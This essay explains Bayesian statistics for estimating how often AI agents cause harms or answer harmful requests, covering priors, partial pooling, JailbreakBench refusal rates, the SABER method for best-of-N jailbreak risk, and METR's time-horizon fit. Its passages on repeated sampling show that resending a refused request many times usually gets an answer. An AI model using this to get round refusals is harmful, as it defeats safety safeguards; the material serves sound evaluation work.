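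Bengio and colleagues also base their argument for averaging on how machine-learning systems usually learn. Many explanations may fit the training data equally well, and standard training objectives reward a system as much for putting all its confidence in one of them as for spreading it over all of them. Bengio and colleagues want an objective that makes the system cover every plausible theory, weighting each by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. The weight falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description, and they leave open which language the description should be written in.

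However, an average may not describe any real model. None of the three kinds of file-handling agent has a 29% chance of deleting something in 100 uses. Suppose 50 companies each use this agent 100 times. Going by the average, about 15 of them will lose files. But they all have the same agent, so the true number will be around 5 if it is careful, 43 if it is sloppy and 50 if it is reckless. An insurer who set aside money for 15 claims would have far too much or far too little. The average failure rate per use, 0.6%, doesn't match any of the profiles either, and using it gives a 46% chance of a deletion in 100 uses.

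The full predictive distribution for the 50 companies avoids this fault because it has one hump near 5 and another near 43, and the insurer would see both. The fault comes from reducing the distribution to its average, which again uses a single value to stand for the rest.

Readers can also use a list of the profiles with their probabilities to decide what to do next. Almost all the uncertainty about the agent is over whether it is careful or sloppy. Another 100 runs would help a good deal in telling the two apart, because a careful agent has a 90% chance of completing them without a failure and a sloppy one has only a 13% chance.

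Bengio and colleagues want a similar safeguard for ambiguous instructions. If a safety rule has several plausible readings, their system should be able to reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. Averaging the risk across readings can obscure this danger. If harm is certain under a reading with a 5% probability and impossible under the others, the average risk is only 5%.

Xiao and colleagues tried choosing among discrete levels with real language models, though they measured ability rather than safety. They used six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, as fixed points that divide the ability scale into seven intervals, and ran each model ten times on 50 questions. A new model's answers to the same questions then give a posterior probability for each interval. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B both scored 65% on 20 questions, but the method could tell them apart because it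 accounts for which questions each model answered correctly.

Using all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most probable interval had a probability of at least 65%. With 10 or fewer, that probability fell below 50%, so an evaluator who named only that interval would more likely be wrong than right. Xiao and colleagues show the probabilities of all seven intervals, so readers can see how close the others come to the most probable one.

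Mistaking one level of ability for the next often does little harm, because models at neighbouring levels perform similarly. The careful and sloppy agents are also next to each other on their list, but mistaking one for the other causes a large error, because the chance of a deletion in 100 uses is 9.5% for the careful agent and 87% for the sloppy one.

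## Combining many prompts and many kinds of harm

Besides deleting files, the agent might leak a password, email a contract to the wrong customer or switch off a backup. Suppose the evaluator lists 20 such harms, writes a test for each and runs every test 20 times, and the agent does nothing wrong in any of the 400 runs.

Suppose also that the evaluator gives each failure rate a uniform prior and assumes that the rates are independent, so that learning one would not change the estimates of the others. Each rate then has the same posterior as the deletion rate, with its peak at zero. The density of a list of rates is the product of the 20 separate densities, so it peaks where all 20 rates are zero. The most probable profile is therefore that of an agent that never does any of these things.

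Yet profiles near this peak have almost no posterior probability. Each rate has a 19% chance of being below 1%, so the chance that all 20 are is 0.19 to the power of 20, or about 4 in 10¹⁵.

| Upper limit | Probability that one given rate is below it | Probability that all 20 rates are below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 4 in 10¹⁵ |
| 5% | 66% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 89% | 10% |
| 20% | 99% | 83% |

There is an even chance that the agent's failure rate on its worst kind of task exceeds 15%. If the agent does each of the 20 kinds of task once more, the full posterior prediction gives a 61% chance of at least one failure, whereas the most probable profile gives 0%.

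The figure of 4 in 10¹⁵ is also somewhat suspect. Under these priors, the chance of a clean record on one harm was 1 in 21 before testing, so the chance of 20 clean records was about 4 in 10²⁷. Getting such an unlikely result is a reason to doubt the priors. Luettgau and colleagues recommend working out what results the prior implies, and checking whether they make sense, before any analysis.

The uniform prior on each rate is not the main cause of the low probability. If all 20 harms instead share one unknown rate with a uniform prior, each harm still has a uniform prior individually, but all 400 clean runs now bear on it. The probability that all 20 rates are below 1% becomes 98%, and the chance of a failure in the next 20 tasks falls to just under 5%. The same runs, with the same prior for each harm, therefore give either 4 in 10¹⁵ or 98%, depending on how the evaluator thinks the harms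 are related.

Neither assumption is very believable. An agent that is careful with files is probably somewhat careful with passwords as well, but not to exactly the same degree.

### A separate posterior for every prompt

Kher and colleagues assume independence between the prompts in a test set, not between kinds of harm. They call the probability that a prompt produces the wanted behaviour its pass rate, and calculate a Beta posterior for each pass rate in the same way as for the agent's deletion rate.

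An evaluator with 100 prompts then has 100 posteriors to summarise. To estimate the average and lowest pass rates across the prompts, Kher and colleagues draw one pass rate from each posterior, record the average and the lowest of these draws, and repeat this 10,000 times. The draws need no further runs of the model and take less than a second.

Their third summary, the number of prompts with a pass rate above some threshold, needs no simulation. Each prompt has a known posterior probability of being above the threshold, so the count behaves like the number of heads from flipping differently weighted coins. For the agent with 20 clean records, the pass rate for each harm has a 66% chance of being above 95%. The expected count is therefore 13 out of 20, give or take 2, while the most probable profile puts all 20 above the threshold.

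The three summaries can differ greatly. When Kher and colleagues compared two models on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a judge preferred the first model about half the time on average, which looks like a tie. But the first model won more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts, and the second on about 20 others.

Their safety example uses JailbreakBench, a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They sent 100 requests to GPT-4o mini. For each request, they started with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which mildly favours refusal rates near 0% or 100%, and updated it on 50 answers. The version they tested dates from July 2024, so the result illustrates the method, not how current models behave.

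The model refused 95 of the 100 requests more than 95% of the time, but there is a 90% posterior probability that it refuses at least one request less than 2% of the time. Anybody who repeats such a request a few times will almost certainly get an answer. One such request among 100 barely changes the average refusal rate. Running each request once wouldn't identify it either, because a single answer doesn't show whether the model answers that request rarely or almost every time.

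The estimated worst failure rate rises as more harms are added to the list, even if the agent passes every test. With 20 clean runs per harm, its median is 15% for 20 harms and 21% for 100. The length of the list doesn't explain the JailbreakBench result, because a refusal rate can have a posterior that close to zero only if the model answered the request repeatedly.

Kher and colleagues also tested a web-searching agent on 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model from March 2026. In a single run with the randomness turned off, it answered 17 questions correctly. After 15 ordinary runs per question, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was 6. The probability that 17 or more questions had a pass rate that high was below 1 in 100 million. Kher and colleagues conclude that a single run overstates reliability.

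But 17 and 6 measure different things. An agent that passes every question 60% of the time would get about 16 of the 27 right in one run and have no question above 90%, and both numbers would be correct. It's fairer to compare the averages, which were 63% in the single run and about 54% under the posterior. That is a difference of two or three questions, and the single run used different settings. Someone who needs the right answer to a particular question every time should still prefer the count above 90%.

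Single runs can also mislead about which tasks are hard. Another agent failed 4 of 15 simulated household tasks in its single run, but solved 2 of those 4 in at least 10 of 15 repeated attempts.

With only a few runs per prompt, the prior can dominate the count. If a model refuses a request twice in two attempts, a uniform prior gives a 14% chance that its refusal rate is above 95%, while a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior gives 82%. These differences add up across requests. On the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues found that the error in the count varied by about 65 requests across five priors of this family with two answers per request, and by about 60 with five answers.

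An evaluator can reduce the number of runs needed by choosing them one at a time. Before each run, Kher and colleagues calculate how much another result on each prompt should reduce the variance of the count, then run the prompt with the largest expected reduction. On the web questions and household tasks, this approach needed 43 to 44% fewer runs than cycling through the prompts in order. It saved no runs on JailbreakBench at the 95% threshold, where nearly all requests behave alike.

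The saving is also smaller than it sounds. Kher and colleagues measure how quickly each method approaches the posterior that all their stored runs would give. By that measure, cycling through the web questions had 3.4 times the error of their method after ten runs per question. When they measured error against the observed pass rates instead, the ratio was only 1.11.

### Letting the harms inform one another

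A hierarchical model assumes that the failure rates come from a shared distribution, and it estimates that distribution along with the rates. The more similar the harms' records are, the narrower the distribution is, and the more each harm's estimate relies on the other harms' runs rather than its own. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

For example, suppose the agent has a worse record on the 20 harms. In 20 runs per harm, 10 harms never occur, 5 occur once, 2 occur twice, 2 occur three times, and one, leaking a password, occurs five times. That makes 20 failures in 400 runs, or 5%. A Beta(1, 19) distribution has the same average and roughly matches the spread of the counts. If the evaluator uses it as the shared distribution, a harm with k failures in 20 runs has an estimated rate of (1 + k)/40.

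| Failures in 20 runs | Observed share | Separate uniform priors | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 9.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 15% | 18.2% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 27.3% | 15% |

Each pooled estimate is a weighted average of the harm's own share of failures and the group's 5%. The weight on the harm's own share is n/(n + a + b). Here it is 50%, because each harm has 20 real runs (n) and the shared distribution counts as another 20 (a + b). With 200 runs per harm, the weight would be 91%.

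This pull toward the group average is called shrinkage, and it allows for luck. The harm with the worst record out of 20 probably has a high failure rate, but it has probably also had some bad luck. If the rates came from this shared distribution, the true rates of the harms that showed five failures in 20 runs would average 15%.

Partial pooling also improves the forecast of total failures. There were 20 failures in the last 400 runs, and partial pooling predicts 20 in the next 400. Separate uniform priors predict 36 because they add an imaginary failure to the record of every harm.

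HiBayES, a software package by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, fits models of this kind, but on the log-odds scale. It models the log-odds of success in each domain as draws from a normal distribution, and also estimates that distribution's mean and standard deviation. Evaluators can nest several levels, such as domains within models and subdomains within domains.

In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions. HiBayES puts the overall figure midway between the two domains. In a safety test, pooling would let thousands of harmless prompts outweigh a smaller set of dangerous ones. The midpoint avoids this by treating both domains as equally important, but that is also a choice, and a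 company might prefer to weight the domains by how much it uses the model for each.

Another example shows why each task needs its own success rate. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models on 165 GAIA tasks, with 10 repeats per task and model. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. A statistical model with a separate success rate for each task, drawn from a Beta distribution, fitted the results better than one without separate rates. If failures cluster like this, ten repeats of one task provide far less information about the agent overall than single runs of ten tasks.

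However, pooling can hide a harm that differs from the others. In the table, the estimate for leaked passwords falls from 25% to 15%, and it would fall much further under a model that allows little variation between harms. In the Claude example, the prior gives a 95% chance that the standard deviation between domains is below about 0.2 in log-odds, which would make the domains nearly alike. The thousands of questions easily outweighed this prior, so the two estimates stayed 37 percentage points apart.

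Twenty runs could not do that. Suppose the group's typical failure rate is 1%, and the evaluator fixes the standard deviation between harms at 0.1 in log-odds. After five leaked passwords in 20 runs, the most probable leak rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.05%. HiBayES doesn't require such a narrow distribution, and Luettgau and colleagues allow more variation between the GAIA tasks. But an evaluator who copied the settings from an example with thousands of questions could almost hide a serious problem.

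Pooling is most dangerous when each harm has few runs, most of the harms look safe, and the exception has a separate cause. If the evaluator knows that the agent has just received a new password tool, its good behaviour with files last month is poor evidence about how it will handle passwords, and password misuse should stay out of the pool. Pooling would also give an untested harm a credible-looking estimate of 5%, based only on the other harms. Printing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates lets readers spot both problems.

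### The prompts in the test and others like them

Five failures in 20 runs may come from one prompt run 20 times or from 20 prompts run once each. The difference matters when users write their own prompts.

For this reason, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions that the test could have included. The same distinction applies to failure rates.

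Suppose two agents both delete the wrong files in 5% of runs, averaged over all tasks. The first has a 5% chance of doing so on each run of any task. The second always does so on one task in 20 and never on the rest. If an evaluator picks a task at random and runs it 20 times, the first agent has a 36% chance of passing every run, but the second has a 95% chance. If the evaluator runs 20 different tasks once each, both have a 36% chance. An evaluator who repeats one task learns a lot about that task but, with the second agent, very little about any other.

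For a forecast about new tasks, the variance of the estimated failure rate has two parts:

variance between tasks / number of tasks + variance within tasks / total number of runs

More repeats reduce only the second part. A forecast about the same fixed tasks leaves out the first part, so its error bar is narrower.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, shows that for 22 language models on three benchmarks, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test questions while the evidence that they differ on similar questions remains weak. The usual error bar, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

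Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. These give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. Mixed models also show where the variation comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on two of the task sets, word problems about simple tables and judgements about logical arguments, but results varied more between questions on the word problems and more between repeated runs of one question on the logical arguments. An evaluator who wants to forecast results on new word problems should therefore use the budget for more questions rather than more repeats.

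Kher and colleagues compute posteriors for the fixed prompts in the test and leave generalisation to other prompts for future work. A hierarchical model can make this wider forecast directly. In the example with 20 failures in 400 runs, the failure rate of an untested harm of the same kind would come from the Beta(1, 19) distribution. The harm would then have a 51% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs. Using just the average rate of 5% gives 64%.

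### Averaging over prompts while plugging in their distribution

Users may send the same harmful request many times, so a developer may want to know what share of such requests a model will answer at least once in N attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SABER for estimating this share. SABER falls between the two reports because it averages over the requests' unknown answer rates but uses a single best estimate of the distribution of those rates.

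The evaluator tries each request n times and counts the harmful answers. SABER assumes that the probabilities of a harmful answer come from a Beta(α, β) distribution across requests, and it chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Averaging over this distribution gives, for large N:

share answered at least once ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N⁻ᵅ

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The formula approximates the same ratio of Beta functions that gave the agent's forecast for 100 uses.

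For example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the model answers 9% of requests on a single attempt. The formula gives 73% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000. If every request had the average rate of 9%, the figure would be more than 99.9% after 100 attempts. The true curve flattens because most of the requests still unanswered have very low rates. The parameter α determines how quickly the model answers those last requests as attempts increase.

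Feng and colleagues mostly use a version that starts from the share S that the model has already answered at least once in n attempts:

share answered at least once in N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)ᵅ

This version needs only α from the fitted distribution. It also relies less on the assumption that the rates follow a Beta distribution exactly.

The evaluation of SABER covered 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B), three ways of producing attempts and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Its mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline. In one combination, the true share was 75.2%, while SABER predicted 74.3% and the baseline predicted 63.4%.

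The paper reports these figures inconsistently. The abstract gives 1.66, the introduction gives 1.25 for the same comparison, and a later passage gives 1.8 against 9.4. The abstract's figures are the ones to use, because the results for the 12 combinations average to 1.66 and 12.04. SABER is clearly better than the baseline whichever figures are used.

The baseline plugs in the observed rate of each request, which is the most probable profile under independent uniform priors. If the model never answered a request in 100 attempts, the baseline therefore assigns that request zero risk at any number of attempts. The baseline was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations, and exact only where the model eventually answered everything. SABER was also too low in nine of them, but usually by one or two percentage points. Its largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true share was 88.6%.

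SABER can work with few attempts per request if there are many requests. In one combination, with 10 attempts at each of the 159 requests, it predicted a share of 93.1% after 50 attempts. The true share was 93.3%, and the baseline predicted 70.6%. With fewer requests, the estimate of the distribution is less certain. When Feng and colleagues used only 40 of the requests, with 100 attempts at each, the average error in predicting 1,000 attempts rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. They also show how to calculate a confidence interval for the prediction that accounts for the uncertainty in α.

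For an agent with 20 harms and no failures, however, SABER fails in the same way as the most probable profile. The probability of 20 clean records rises as α approaches zero, so the best fit is α = 0, and the predicted share is zero for any number of attempts. The evaluator has averaged over the rates of the individual harms, but has used a single fitted distribution in which all of those rates are zero. To avoid this, the evaluator must also average over α and β, which requires a prior for them.

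## Setting the prior when experts disagree

Most forecasts for the file-handling agent so far start from the uniform prior, which assumes a 50% chance, before the first test, that the agent deletes the wrong files in more than half of its runs. Few people would believe this of a product that a company is about to install, and other priors give very different forecasts from the same results.

The table shows the chance of at least one wrong deletion in the next 100 uses, for four priors and three test results.

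| Prior | After 0 in 20 | After 1 in 20 | After 0 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 83% | 97% | 4.8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 59% | 93% | 2.4% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 17% | 87% | 0.5% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 46% | 71% | 4.5% |

The first three priors treat failure and success symmetrically, and statisticians use each of them when they want the prior to have little influence. After one failure in 20 runs, their forecasts lie within about 10 percentage points of each other. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) also found similar results under the uniform and Jeffreys priors in medical data that included adverse events. After 20 runs without a failure, however, the three priors' forecasts range from 17% to 83%.

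### Counting a prior in imagined tests

A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect on the posterior as adding a failures in a + b imagined tests to the real results. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), adds one failure in two tests, the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), adds half a failure in one, and Beta(1, 99) adds one failure in 100. After n real tests, the prior mean has a weight of (a + b)/(a + b + n) in the posterior mean. With 20 real tests, that weight is 9% for the uniform prior, 5% for the Jeffreys prior and 83% for Beta(1, 99).

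The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft from the US drug regulator, asks drug companies to state and justify the same number when they use a prior in a clinical trial. This number is the prior's effective sample size, meaning how many patients' data would carry as much information as the prior.

A prior with little weight can still determine the forecast. If n test runs have produced no failures, the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n), where a is the number of imagined failures in the prior and b is the number of imagined clean runs. Halving a therefore roughly halves the estimated failure rate, and this remains true until a test fails. After 2,000 clean runs, the Jeffreys forecast is still only half the uniform one, because the Jeffreys prior contains half an imagined failure and the uniform prior contains one. The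 forecast from Beta(1, 99), which also contains one imagined failure, is by then close to the uniform forecast, because the real clean runs far outnumber the 99 imagined ones.

### Priors that are meant to be neutral

An evaluator who wants to keep personal opinion out of the report can use a reference prior, a standard choice that anyone can look up. There are several, because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) compares three. The uniform prior, which the paper calls the Laplace prior, is flat in the failure rate, the Haldane prior is flat in the log-odds, and the Jeffreys prior is flat on a scale in between. The Haldane prior is the limit of Beta(a, a) as a approaches zero, and the forecast failure rate for an agent with no recorded failures approaches zero along with a.

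Harold Jeffreys devised his prior so that the answer would not depend on the scale used to express the unknown quantity. But its density is infinite at a failure rate of exactly zero, so when a test finds no failures, the prior pushes the estimate further toward zero. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) compares the common priors with the rule of thumb that after n trials without a failure, 3/n is roughly a 95% upper confidence limit for the failure rate. For the agent, the rule gives 15%, compared with upper bounds of 13% under the uniform prior and 9% under Jeffreys. Only the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule, and the paper recommends the uniform one.

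Jeffreys also proposed another prior, for people who think that a system may never fail. As *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes it, the prior gives equal probability to "never fails" and "always fails", and spreads the rest evenly over the failure rates in between. If "never fails" and "always fails" each get a quarter, the probability that the system never fails is (n + 1)/(n + 3) after n clean tests. For the agent this is 21/23, or 91%, and the chance of a deletion in the next 100 uses drops to 7%. The paper calls this prior ingenious but ad hoc.

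So the choice among supposedly neutral priors can by itself lower the forecast from 83% to 7% or less. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) defends reference priors as shared conventions for use when prior information is missing, provided nobody takes them to represent ignorance. That seems right for comparing many models in one table, where a shared convention keeps the comparison fair, but a convention is a weak basis for telling one company what will happen to its files.

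### Asking experts

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that an evaluator should use real prior knowledge when tests have found no failures. They find it fairly easy to ask an expert for the average failure rate they expect and a value they are 95% sure the rate is below, and then fit a Beta distribution to the answers. If an expert expects one wrong deletion in 100 runs and is 95% sure the rate is below 3%, the fitted distribution is Beta(1, 99).

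The paper's own example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The prior for the new agent's risk has the old risk, 0.15%, as its expected value and assigns a 95% probability to the new risk being below 0.75%. The fitted prior is Beta(0.042, 27.96), which carries about as much weight as data from 28 patients. After the 167 real patients, the estimated risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%, compared with an upper bound of 1.8% from the rule of three.

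The fitted prior also has implications that the expert was never asked about. Beta(0.042, 27.96) implies roughly a two-in-three chance that the new substance harms fewer than one patient in a million, which a radiologist might well reject. An evaluator who uses this method should check such implications with the expert before testing starts. It would also help to ask directly how likely a clean run of 20 is, since people who know the agent may find that easier to judge than a percentile of a failure rate.

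Eliciting a prior from experts also works better when they can start from an older product with a known risk. For a new kind of failure such as calculator hacking, they would have had nothing comparable.

### Sceptical and favourable priors side by side

When experts disagree, the evaluator can use several priors instead of averaging the experts' views. The FDA draft describes sceptical priors, which suit a field where similar drugs have repeatedly failed, and enthusiastic priors, which reflect some optimism about the drug. It also asks sponsors to plan analyses under a range of reasonable priors, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

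A sceptic might expect the agent to make one wrong deletion in 20 runs, which we can write as Beta(1, 19), and an optimist might expect one in 1,000, or Beta(1, 999).

| | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deletion in 100 uses, before any test | 84% | 9.1% |
| The same, after 20 clean runs | 72% | 8.9% |
| Clean runs needed to bring it down to 20% | 381 | None |

Reports usually leave out the row for the forecast before any test. Without it, a company that accepts risks of up to 20% could read "9% after testing" as a good test result, when the optimist would have approved the agent without running it once. The sceptic's forecast has moved more, but it too still depends mostly on the prior. The company can see from the two columns together that 20 runs can't settle the matter and that about 400 clean runs would.

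A pessimistic prior can lead to a less cautious decision. Winkler's co-author Smith had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after some 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule of three's deliberately high estimate of the test's false-positive rate, she had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. With the estimate that Winkler and colleagues thought most accurate, the chance was 5.3%. The higher false-positive rate made the disorder seem less likely because it made a false alarm more plausible. An evaluator would make the same mistake with a monitor that watches an AI agent and has never raised a false alarm, if assuming a deliberately high false-alarm rate led the company to dismiss the first alert. Winkler and colleagues conclude that the inputs should be candid and that any caution should be applied in the decision.

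The statistician Gelman (2017) argues on his blog that every part of an analysis, including the conventional parts, needs a justification and a paper trail. He was responding to the common worry that an informative prior lets the analyst rig the answer. He traces some wrong published claims about beauty and the sex of children to a uniform prior on the size of the effect, which ignored a large literature showing that sex ratios hardly vary. A developer who has already seen 20 clean runs can still choose between 83% and 7% without using any prior that a textbook would call biased. The FDA draft tells sponsors to specify the prior, and how they arrived at it, in the trial's protocol. An evaluator can easily do the same before the first run.

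### Borrowing from earlier models

Test results can also be used to set a prior, and they depend less on personal judgment than expert opinion does. Ergun and colleagues tried this on a large scale for abilities rather than harms, although a few of their tests counted successful attacks. Their program predicts whether a model will succeed on the items of a benchmark, given 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 of its results on that benchmark. The prior mean is the model's average success rate on other benchmarks, weighted equally, and comes from about 17.7 million public results. If there is too little data on a model, the program uses the average for all models, about 51%. The prior has the same weight as two test results.

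They replayed the method on 79 system-benchmark pairs, using eight random selections of results for each. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The average column gives the mean score across all six amounts of data.

| Prior mean | Imagined tests | Average score | Score after 31 results |
|---|---|---|---|
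| From public results | 2 | 0.2003 | 0.1742 |
| From public results | 8 | 0.2094 | 0.1759 |
| From public results | 32 | 0.2288 | 0.1919 |
| Always 50% | 2 | 0.1996 | 0.1742 |
| Always 10% | 2 | 0.2420 | 0.1751 |
| Always 90% | 2 | 0.2320 | 0.1744 |

Using the millions of public results to set the prior gave very slightly worse forecasts than a prior mean of 50% for everything, and giving those results more weight made the forecasts worse. In 46 of the 79 pairings, though, the program had fallen back on the overall average of 51%, so the comparison provides little evidence about model-specific priors. Ergun and colleagues had also tuned their method on these pairings, and they did not check whether its credible intervals contain the true rates as often as they should.

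The other finding is that the starting point soon matters little. After 31 results, the prior carries only 2/33 of the weight, or 6.1%, so even prior means of 10% and 90% lead to forecasts within 5 percentage points of each other. That difference is small for success rates around a half but large for rare failures. Suppose two evaluators of the file-handling agent start from expected failure rates of 10% and 90%, each worth two imagined tests, and both see 31 clean runs. They then estimate failure rates of 0.6% and 5.5%, and put the chance of at least one deletion in the next 100 uses at 25% and 92%.

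The study also doesn't show how far to trust the previous model's results, which is what a safety evaluator most wants to know. Its priors come from the same model on other tasks, never from a predecessor on the same task. Hariri and colleagues simulated that case, but with biased coins instead of language models. They made eight artificial models with 30 questions each, altered each model slightly to imitate an update, and used the old version's results as the prior for the new one. The update changed the ranking of the eight models in about 86% of the simulations. Using the old results still made the ranking more accurate when there were few new trials. As new trials accumulated, the heaviest priors, such as one with 16 old trials per question, did worse than a uniform prior.

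An example shows what goes wrong when the new model really is different. The previous agent deleted the wrong files twice in 2,000 runs. The new agent has a new file tool. The evaluator can use the old record in several ways.

| Use of the old record | Chance of a deletion in 100 uses, if the new agent has 0 in 20 | Estimated failure rate, if it has 2 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it (uniform prior) | 83% | 13.6% |
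| Count every old run in full | 13% | 0.25% |
| Count 100 old runs as one | 72% | 7.2% |
| Even chance that it applies, otherwise uniform | 17% | 13.5% |

Counting every old run in full is badly misleading if the agent has changed. Two failures in 20 new runs should worry an engineer, yet the estimate stays at one failure in 400 runs because the 2,000 old runs outweigh the new ones. The FDA draft warns of the same problem in trials on children, where adult results counted at full weight would often meet the criteria for success whatever happened to the children. The FDA does accept borrowing data from earlier trials. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after an analysis that included an earlier trial of the same product. But an AI developer's product rarely stays the same from one version to the next, as the shifts in failure rates between GPT-5.4 and its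 predecessor showed.

The table's last two rows are standard remedies. Counting 100 old runs as one is a fixed discount, which limits the error when the old record doesn't apply but wastes useful evidence when it does. The last row is a mixture prior, which adapts to the new results. Two failures cut the probability that the old record applies from 50% to about 1%, while 20 clean runs raise it to 95%. The mixture is the better choice here, though someone still has to justify the initial 50%. It also adjusts only to differences that appear in the tests, so if a new agent behaves like the old one in testing but differently in use, the old record would still count in its favor.

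### Leaving the prior to the reader

An evaluator can instead report the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the tests favour one profile over another, and let readers supply the prior. The chance of 20 clean runs is 98% under the careful profile (a failure rate of 0.1%) and 67% under the sloppy one (2%), so the ratio is about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the careful profile. Readers multiply their own odds of careful against sloppy by this ratio. Someone who thought the sloppy profile ten times as likely as the careful one would now think it about seven times as likely.

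This figure contains no hidden prior, and it shows how little evidence 20 clean runs provide. The evaluator would need about 156 clean runs for a ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of the safer profile. A single failure in 20 runs would favour the 2% profile by about 14 to 1.

The likelihood ratio needs no prior only when both profiles are exact rates. A company may instead want to know whether the failure rate is below or above 1%, and then the evaluator needs a prior to average the likelihood over the rates on each side. If all rates within each side are equally likely, 20 clean runs favour "below 1%" by 23 to 1. If the company also rules out rates above 5%, the same runs favour "below 1%" by only 1.6 to 1. Forensic scientists have the same difficulty when they give a court a likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the judge or jury. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* still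 has to choose a prior for an unknown rate inside the calculation, and it does so by examining how the prior affects the final ratio.

Most customers will need a forecast as well as a likelihood ratio. Regulators and other specialists can combine the ratio with their own priors, but a manager with no view about file-handling agents can't use a ratio of 1.5 to 1 to work out how many backup slots are needed.

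### Is the forecast a finding or an assumption?

The main objection to reporting the full posterior follows from these numbers. "An 83% chance of a wrong deletion" sounds like a measurement, but it combines 20 clean test runs with a prior that experts dispute. Winkler and colleagues favour the full distribution, yet they say that an analysis cannot count as objective when respectable neutral priors lead to such different results.

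The objection is valid up to a point, but reporting the most probable value doesn't answer it. All four priors in the first table give a posterior mode of zero after 20 clean runs, so four evaluators who disagree about whether the risk is 17% or 83% would all report zero, and the company wouldn't learn that they disagree. The mode can also change with the prior. An evaluator who starts from Beta(2, 38), which has the same 5% average as the sceptic's prior but a different shape, gets a mode of 1.7%. Using that value gives an 82% chance of a deletion in 100 uses, compared with 0% for the others.

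The observed share of failures needs no prior if it is used only to describe the test results. Using it as a forecast, called a plug-in prediction, assumes that the true failure rate exactly equals the share observed in 20 runs, which is a stronger and less plausible assumption than any of the priors in the table.

The objection does rule out reporting a single forecast with its prior in a footnote. Reporting two or three forecasts, each with its prior named and alongside the forecast from before the tests, would answer most of the objection. A reader may still suspect that the evaluator picked two convenient priors out of hundreds, and the usual answer is to calculate the worst case over a collection of priors.

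### METR's accidental prior

A prior can also affect a published number without anyone intending it to. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, described such a case in a March 2026 note. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Safety researchers use it to judge how much a model could do without supervision.

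METR runs each model several times on about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and the slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the h and β that make the observed results most probable. But until 3 March 2026, its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it deliberately to keep a model from fitting noise in the data.

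The penalty acts as a bell-curve prior centred on zero. The posterior mode maximises the log of the likelihood plus the log of the prior, and the log of this prior is a constant minus a multiple of β², which matches the penalty. METR had therefore been publishing posterior modes under a prior whose most probable slope was zero. A slope of zero would mean that a model was as likely to complete a 20-hour task as a one-second task, which nobody at METR believed.

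The prior made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model usually succeeds on most tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Suppose the data show that a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its time horizon is 8 hours, and with a slope of 0.9 it is 9.3 hours. For weak models, the prior tended to make the time horizon too short. When METR removed the penalty that this prior imposed, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

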